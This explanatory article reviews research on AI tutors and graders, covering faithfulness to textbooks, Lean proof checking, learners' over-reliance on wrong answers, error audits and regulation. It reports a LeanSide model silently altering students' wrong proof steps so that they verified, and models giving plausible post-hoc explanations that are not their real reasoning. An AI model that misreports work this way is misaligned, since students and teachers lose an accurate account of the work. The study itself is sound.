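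*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) uses nine embedding models to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity." Eight models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave them equal scores. The negation scored at least 0.93 with every model. Across many sentence pairs that people considered nearly equivalent, the negation scored higher than the paraphrase in about 23 percent of cases.

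Cao didn't test the embedding model that Sovrano and Bacchelli used, so we don't know how often their score is high for explanations that contradict the textbook. But if the textbook says "The control group does not receive the treatment" and a tutor says the group does receive it, the similarity score could well be high.

A correct statement can also lose credit under this score if its wording differs from the textbook's. The median of 0 percent without retrieval suggests that this happened often. At least half of these answers had no matching clause, although a correct answer to a common Java question would probably agree with something in a 773-page Java textbook. A tutor that applies the book's rule to a new example could lose credit in the same way.

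This makes it hard to read the percentages as rates of unsupported claims. Ostrowska, Kukla and colleagues (2026), in *From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding*, report faithfulness of up to 0.97 for a tutor that answers from teachers' materials, but a judge model scored it. The tutors and materials also differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the measure. The comparison between Sovrano and Bacchelli's two retrieval methods is more informative because they scored both the same way. Even there, some of the gain could come from models reusing more of the book's wording when they receive more of its text.

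### When a tutor should go beyond the book

A student who doesn't understand the textbook's explanation needs a different one, and a tutor might offer a new example or an analogy. A tutor might also correct an outdated fact in the textbook. Sovrano and Bacchelli acknowledge that education doesn't always require strict adherence to the textbook. Adherence matters more when an exam expects a particular definition, or when students may use only the methods they have been taught.

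Added material causes trouble mainly when it looks like part of the book. Recommending UTF8TextConverter is helpful if it works in the student's version of Pharo, but if it doesn't, a student who believes the page reference will waste time searching the book. A tutor could avoid this by labeling what it adds, as in this invented answer about control groups.

| Tutor's sentence | Label |
|---|---|
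| "The control group does not receive the treatment." | Textbook, page 12 |
| "In your experiment, that is tray B." | Applied to your report |
| "In a drug trial, the control group might get a pill with no drug in it." | Added by the tutor |

The model's own labels could be wrong, so a program should check them. It can search page 12 for the exact quotation and use an entailment checker for paraphrases. If neither finds support, the program should label the sentence "added". This would sometimes mislabel a good paraphrase, but that is less harmful than attributing an invented claim to the textbook. The student has to check an "added" sentence elsewhere, because the label doesn't show whether it is true.

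A tutor can also show the source before the explanation. *BLADE* (2026) describes a tutor that links to the relevant moments in recorded lectures and emphasizes course excerpts over direct answers.

### Checking a proof step by step

A tutor can quote the right theorem from the textbook and still apply it where its conditions don't hold. *Proof checkers* can catch such mistakes. The best known is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step.

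Suppose a student wants to prove that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all whole numbers from 0 up. One method is *induction*, which means proving the case *b* = 0 and then showing that whenever the claim holds for *b* = *d*, it also holds for *b* = *d* + 1.

1. If *b* = 0, both sides equal *a*.
2. Assume that *a* + *d* = *d* + *a*.
3. For the next number, the left side is *a* + (*d* + 1) = (*a* + *d*) + 1, and the right side is (*d* + 1) + *a* = (*d* + *a*) + 1.
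4. By the assumption, *a* + *d* and *d* + *a* are equal, so the two sides are equal.

If the student skips step 4 and declares the two sides equal, Lean reports an error because (*a* + *d*) + 1 and (*d* + *a*) + 1 are still different expressions. A language model might overlook the missing step because the conclusion is true.

*LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor that uses this kind of check. Students write in ordinary language, a language model translates each step into Lean, and Lean checks it. When a step fails, the model suggests 12 possible next steps. Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the search continues until it finds a complete proof or reaches a limit. The model then turns the verified next step into a hint, though it could still describe the step wrongly.

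Two graduate students with teaching experience rated feedback on 21 flawed proofs without knowing which system had written it. On a scale from 1 to 5, LeanTutor's hints averaged 3.7 for accuracy, compared with 3.1 for the same language model without Lean. Its suggested next steps scored 3.7, compared with 2.8, and the two systems tied at 3.4 for identifying the student's error. But the test included only proofs that the model had translated correctly into Lean.

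### Did Lean check what the student wrote?

LeanTutor's model, GPT-4o mini, correctly translated only 18 percent of valid proofs and 30 percent of flawed ones into Lean, even with an instructor's solution to consult. In about half of its wrong translations, it copied a step from the instructor's solution instead of translating the student's. A Lean error can therefore come from the student's proof or from the model's translation.

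A newer tutor from the same university does much better. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) studied its use in a linear algebra course at Berkeley, covering 23 sessions in which students wrote 137 proofs. Experts found that the system's translation had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7 percent) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (18.8 percent). Translation was therefore less reliable on incorrect steps, where students most needed feedback.

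Of these 40 changes, 12 happened because the language model silently corrected a student's mistake. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns) and so multiply two matrices whose sizes don't fit. Lean can't process that statement, so the language model kept revising the translation until Lean accepted it. This fixed the mistake in the translation, so the student saw a green mark beside a wrong step.

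To expose such changes, LeanSide translates each Lean statement back into ordinary language and shows it beside the student's step. Before submitting, students must click "this is what I meant" or "not what I meant" for every step. Their judgments matched the experts' on 83 percent of the unfaithful steps, and some students discovered a mistake of their own when they noticed that the translation had corrected it. But students usually dealt with error messages first, and in three cases they missed an unfaithful translation and so lost time.

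LeanSide also marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error, although it rejected only 4 percent of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully. A proof has many steps, so small error rates add up. The system was designed for quick replies, and it rejected some valid but unusual steps because it couldn't prove them.

A translation can be valid Lean and still state the wrong theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example about the maximum of a function in which changing the order of two phrases makes the claim trivial. The same thing happens in everyday language. "Some student is at least as tall as every student" means that the class has a tallest member. "For every student, some student is at least as tall" is trivially true, because each student is as tall as themselves. Lean would accept a proof of the second statement even if the student meant the first.

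Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs in 227 statements from university textbooks. A system built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2 percent of the statements, but two judge models accepted the translation as faithful for only 57.7 percent of the 227. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections. Letting the system revise its work after Lean's error messages greatly increased the share of valid translations, but nearly half of that gain came from translations the judges rejected. This resembles LeanSide's silent corrections.

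Newer models are much better at this task. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83 percent of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5. Two AI models reviewed the 54 rejections more closely and attributed only 4 to translation errors. They didn't review the accepted translations, and the textbooks may have been in both translating models' training data. Textbook statements are also more polished than students' unfinished or mistaken steps.

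Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* that a statement's meaning depends on the surrounding text and on unwritten conventions. Even a perfect translator would therefore need to know the course. Translating the textbook into Lean in advance could help, and *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) describes doing this for a book on probability. Experts could check the translated definitions and theorems once, and the tutor could reuse them for every student, though it would still have to translate each student's proof.

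### What a proof checker can't explain

Lean can show that a step fails without explaining the student's mistake. Experts reviewed 97 of LeanSide's messages about faulty steps and judged that 61 identified the problem as a human helper would. Many of the others concerned small technical details. One student got a message about a "conjugate transpose", which involves complex numbers, although the course used only real ones.

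The system can also verify a step for a reason the student didn't have in mind. One student found that a verified step was true only because both sides were zero. In another case, the system had proved a step using the conclusion the student was trying to reach. The students learned this from comments in the Lean code, which most participants found of little use.

A proof checker also doesn't test whether a proof is clear or suits the course. Gohr, Lawn and colleagues therefore built an assistant from language models alone (*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, 2026). It comments on style as well as correctness, and a version runs on a homework platform at Imperial College London.

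The researchers tested the assistant on 65 answers to first-year problems, some with deliberate mistakes. Two people graded each answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers then settled any disagreements between them. To evaluate the assistant, the researchers had other models infer a grade from its comments without seeing the student's answer. For the best version, these grades had a correlation of at least 0.57 with the settled grades, whichever of five models inferred them. The two people's original grades had a correlation of only 0.49 with each other. But settled grades are probably less erratic than either person's own, which favors the assistant in this comparison. The researchers had also used about half of the problems while developing the assistant's instructions. And a comment can imply the right grade while giving a wrong reason for it.

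When the assistant reviewed the course's own model solutions, most of its objections came from missing information about the course, such as which earlier results students could use. It also found real errors, including two solutions that proved the wrong statement. Gohr and colleagues found that telling the assistant what students may assume would prevent most of the false objections.

They also gave it five unusual problems. It failed on all five with GPT-4.1 and did well on two with o4-mini or GPT-5. One problem asked for a proof that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. The student's solution was short and correct. Every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, so at least one of these remainders occurs for infinitely many primes. Adding the prime 5 to a prime that leaves 1, or the prime 7 to a prime that leaves 5, gives a multiple of 6.

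GPT-4.1 told the student that this proof had significant gaps. It suggested using the infinitely many primes that leave a remainder of 3, but 3 is the only such prime, because every number with that remainder is divisible by 3. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.1, but the example shows what a proof checker could add, since Lean would reject any attempt to prove that there are infinitely many such primes.

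The researchers then submitted a different proof of the same result, this one using Dirichlet's theorem, an advanced result about primes. They told the assistant that the problem came from an elementary course. o4-mini and GPT-5 correctly objected that the theorem was too advanced for that course. Lean would accept the theorem if its library contained a proof of it, unless someone had restricted which results students could use.

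Guo and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A language model would write feedback on the student's overall reasoning, and a proof checker would test the feedback's mathematical claims before the student saw them. The tutor would still have to translate those claims into Lean correctly.

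## What should teachers and schools require?

A student who asks a tutor what a control group is usually doesn't know, so if the tutor wrongly replies that it is the group that gets the treatment, the student lacks the knowledge to notice the mistake. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of AI in programming courses, points out that fluent output can be most persuasive when the learner knows least.

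### How often do learners catch a wrong explanation?

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a statistics chatbot programmed to make particular factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could consult an online textbook and search engines while they worked through practice problems. They could click a button to report a faulty reply, for which the researchers offered a small bonus. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), participants still had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

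Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the drop in accuracy suggests that many believed what they read. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This doesn't work for beginners, who know too little to notice many conflicts. Participants with less prior knowledge also lost more accuracy when they encountered errors.

An explanation that leaves something out is especially hard to judge. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) found that students who knew enough physics could assess ChatGPT's answers, but those who knew less had trouble telling a complete answer from one that was accurate but missed the key point. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning with planted errors. They missed the error and relied heavily on the reasoning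 in 27.5 percent of trials with a missing step, compared with 14.5 percent of trials with a contradiction.

Students sometimes trust AI too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyzed 315 attempts to answer quiz questions with ChatGPT's help. In 46 of them, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly. This was more common than following an incorrect suggestion, but the comparison depends on how often ChatGPT was wrong, since students can follow an incorrect suggestion only if they get one.

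Knowledge also affects how students use a tutor. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 212 university students had access to GPT while they studied Python or game theory. Those with more background knowledge were more likely to try a problem before asking for help and to question or correct GPT's replies. Students who did these things scored higher on a later exam without AI. The researchers didn't assign these habits, so the habits may not have caused the higher scores.

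### Can students learn to check?

A written warning seems to do little. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave high school seniors math puzzles with ChatGPT suggestions, half of which were wrong. The students adopted 52.1 percent of the wrong suggestions, and reading a short text about ChatGPT's limits beforehand did not lower that rate. According to a University of Warwick summary, the text may also have led students to reject correct suggestions more often. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) also questions whether a notice saying "The responses may contain incorrect information" is effective.

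Practice may work better. Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (*The Illusion of Understanding*, 2025) studied middle school students who used ChatGPT for science tasks. Of the replies that experts considered poor, the 63 students rated 71.4 percent as clear and useful, according to AI for Education's *The AI Confidence Trap*. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026) then tried a two-hour workshop in which students aged 13 to 15 practiced judging replies and revising prompts.

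Two days later, the students solved science problems with a chatbot. Some of the prompts the researchers suggested left out important information. When students used one of these prompts, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the others. The workshop group also judged the chatbot's replies more accurately. Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

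Changing the chatbot can also help. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), shorter replies helped learners notice faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more often. Learners adopted fewer wrong replies when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Expressing uncertainty about every reply doesn't help students decide which ones to check.

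### Does an explanation help people overrule the AI?

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), university students solved ten visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. Most of the students also saw an AI system's suggested answers, which were right for six puzzles and wrong for four. One group of 20 read a written explanation of each suggestion, and another group of 20 saw the probability the AI system gave each option.

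When the AI suggestion was wrong, students who read explanations found the right answer in 13 of 80 attempts (16.2 percent), and those who saw probabilities did so in 30 of 80 (37.5 percent). Fluent explanations may therefore make errors harder to reject, but the evidence is weak. The researchers compared four kinds of AI support, and the differences fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .055). Differences this large would appear in about 1 in 18 experiments even if the kind of support had no effect. The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI systems, and one system's wrong answers may have been more tempting than the other's.

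The result was reversed on verbal logic questions from a law school admission test. When the AI system's suggestion was wrong, students who read explanations overruled it and found the right answer 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 35.0 percent for those who saw probabilities and 27.5 percent for those who saw only the suggestion. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written problems better than visual ones. The system also often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers on these questions, so the probabilities were a poor warning of errors.

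Another possible reason is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the explanation. The student with the cress report can similarly check the comment "Your report has no control group" against the report. A student who is still learning what a control group is also needs a textbook.

### What to require for practice, feedback and grades

The requirements should depend on what the reader can check and how much harm a mistake would do.

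| Use | What the tool should provide | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation for practice | A link to the passage that supports each claim, and a label on anything the tool adds | The student opens the passage |
| Feedback on a draft | A quotation from the student's work beside each comment | The student compares the two, and the teacher checks a sample |
| A grade that counts | The rubric line, the evidence and the deduction for each lost mark | The teacher confirms the grade, and another person re-marks the work on appeal |

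Some evidence supports requiring sources. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong answers more, while sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones. But Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that some people always check a chatbot's answers and others never do, even when they have fact-checking tools. A teacher could make checking part of the assignment by having students copy out the textbook sentence that supports the explanation. Li also suggests that teachers keep chatbots from students until they have learned the basics of a topic.

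Teachers can tolerate more mistakes in feedback on a draft because the student wrote the draft and can dispute a comment before it affects a mark. Comments are easier to dispute when they quote the draft. The student may still misunderstand what the rubric means by a control group, so the teacher remains responsible for comments about the rubric.

A teacher who confirms a tool's grade should mark the work before seeing that grade. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students answered puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI system's answer. When the two answers differed, students with the lowest confidence switched to the AI system's answer 81.8 percent of the time, and those with the highest confidence switched 35.9 percent of the time. After the students saw an explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy did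 not improve. A teacher who reads a persuasive explanation for a grade of 6 may likewise become more confident in it without good reason.

Asking the model to reconsider a mark doesn't count as an appeal, because the student could get a gracious reply that doesn't explain the mark. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify which of several answers a teenager had written. In 603 sessions, the researchers then told the model which answer was the teenager's and asked it to explain its reasoning. The models blamed the text or the setup in 4 of those sessions. DeepSeek V4 opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, although in one set of tests it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. The researchers conclude that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached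 its judgment.

### Does the stated reason have to be the real one?

There is a fairly strong case for accepting any justification that the student's work and the rubric support. If the student measured each tray only once and the rubric takes marks off for that, the deduction is justified, whatever happened inside the model. Schools already treat teachers this way. Neat handwriting may sway a teacher who doesn't realize it, but an appeal examines the work and the rubric, not what influenced the teacher. No current test can establish the full cause of a single mark, so a school that insisted on knowing it could not use language models for grading.

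Rubrics leave room for judgment. Suppose a rubric allows either a 6 or a 7 for a sound method with one round of measurements. If the model gives 7 to long reports and 6 to short ones, every mark could be justified on appeal, but students with equally good methods would get different marks. If the model responded to students' names instead of length, the same justifications would hide discrimination. A reviewer who sees only one report cannot detect either problem.

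For practice explanations and most feedback, a sound justification is enough, because the student can learn from it even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. But irrelevant details can still affect which faults the model mentions, and the student can check only the comments it wrote.

Schools should require more of tools that assign grades. A school can't demand proof of what caused each mark, but it can test the tool as a whole by changing names, length or teachers' remarks and checking whether the marks change. It can also prefer tools that calculate the mark from separate answers about the rubric, because the stated deductions then produce the mark. On appeal, a person can mark the work from scratch and give their own reasons, which makes the model's reasons less important.

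### How to audit a sample

A school that relies on complaints to count its errors will underestimate them. If students reported 15 percent of errors, as in Li's experiment, three complaints would correspond to about 20 errors. Checking a random sample gives a better estimate.

Suppose a teacher checks 60 randomly chosen comments and finds no errors. This doesn't mean that the tool makes none. If a fraction *p* of all its comments are wrong, the chance that *n* random comments are all correct is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest error rate reasonably compatible with a clean sample, at 95 percent confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

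$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

So the true error rate could still be about 5 percent, or one or two wrong comments in a class of 30 if each student gets one comment. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of comments checked gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate. The table gives the limit for samples that do contain errors.

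| Errors found | Upper limit, 60 comments | Upper limit, 300 comments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 2.6% |

These limits assume that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only half, finding none in a sample of 60 is compatible with a true error rate of almost 10 percent. Reviewers should therefore read the student's work and note its main faults before they read the tool's comment. Otherwise they may overlook what the comment leaves out.

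*EduWild* (2026), a study of teacher-configured chatbots, includes two categories of chatbot error that a school could borrow. A *missed error* occurs when the chatbot overlooks or approves a student's mistake, such as replying "Exactly right, well done" to 7 × 8 = 54. A *false error* occurs when it marks correct work as wrong, such as a valid proof that differs from the answer key. A school should count the two separately, because students have more reason to complain about false errors than about undeserved praise.

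The sample should cover every assignment and include enough weak work, since errors in feedback tend to cluster on particular tasks and on flawed answers. Sixty comments spread over twelve assignments can be enough to estimate the tool's overall error rate, but five comments per assignment are too few to estimate the rate for each one. Even if all five are correct, the true error rate on that assignment could be as high as 45 percent.

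A school should repeat the audit when the supplier changes the model. Researchers at the University of Wollongong took cases in which a ChatGPT-4 tutor for law students had given poor feedback and reran them with newer models, including ChatGPT-4.5. Using cases where ChatGPT-4 had done badly should have favored the newer models, but they did not consistently do better and were sometimes less accurate. Although these models are now old, the result is a good reason not to assume that an upgrade will improve feedback.

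Checking comments against students' work tests source faithfulness only, so an audit of grades should also include tests for hidden influences.

### What the rules demand

The European Union's AI Act classifies some uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding who gets into a school, evaluating what students have learned and monitoring exams for cheating. A tool that marks lab reports could therefore fall under the rules for high-risk systems, which include requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

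Those rules don't apply yet. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them until December 2, 2027 for educational uses, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo, a legal commentator who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment delayed the rules without fixing the Act's underlying problems.

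Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. A grade that keeps a student out of university might qualify, but a comment on homework almost certainly wouldn't. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A school could probably comply by saying that the tool proposed a 6 and a teacher confirmed it, and by listing the parts of the rubric that the report failed to meet. This wouldn't establish what led the model to propose a 6. Since the right applies only to high-risk systems, students may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

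England already has standards, but they are guidance addressed mainly to suppliers. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (updated January 2026) covers AI tutors and automated marking and feedback. It says suppliers should support their claims with evidence, test new versions before release and make it clear to users how their products reach decisions. Products should not deceive users or express unjustified confidence. Those that students use directly should record prompts and responses, which would help a school draw an audit sample. They should also not show full solutions until the student has made a genuine attempt.

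The standards set no maximum error rate and don't require tutors to cite sources. They require a formal complaints procedure, but it is for safety problems with the software, so it doesn't replace an appeal against a mark. The department also points to UK data protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. A general description of how the tool marks might satisfy that law without explaining why a particular student got a 6.

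It isn't always clear how to apply the standards to a particular product. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* asks for examples that illustrate them, to be used in an online resource the university is developing with the department. Meanwhile, a school can write more specific terms into its contract with a supplier, such as quotations beside every comment, access to records for audits, and notice before the model changes.
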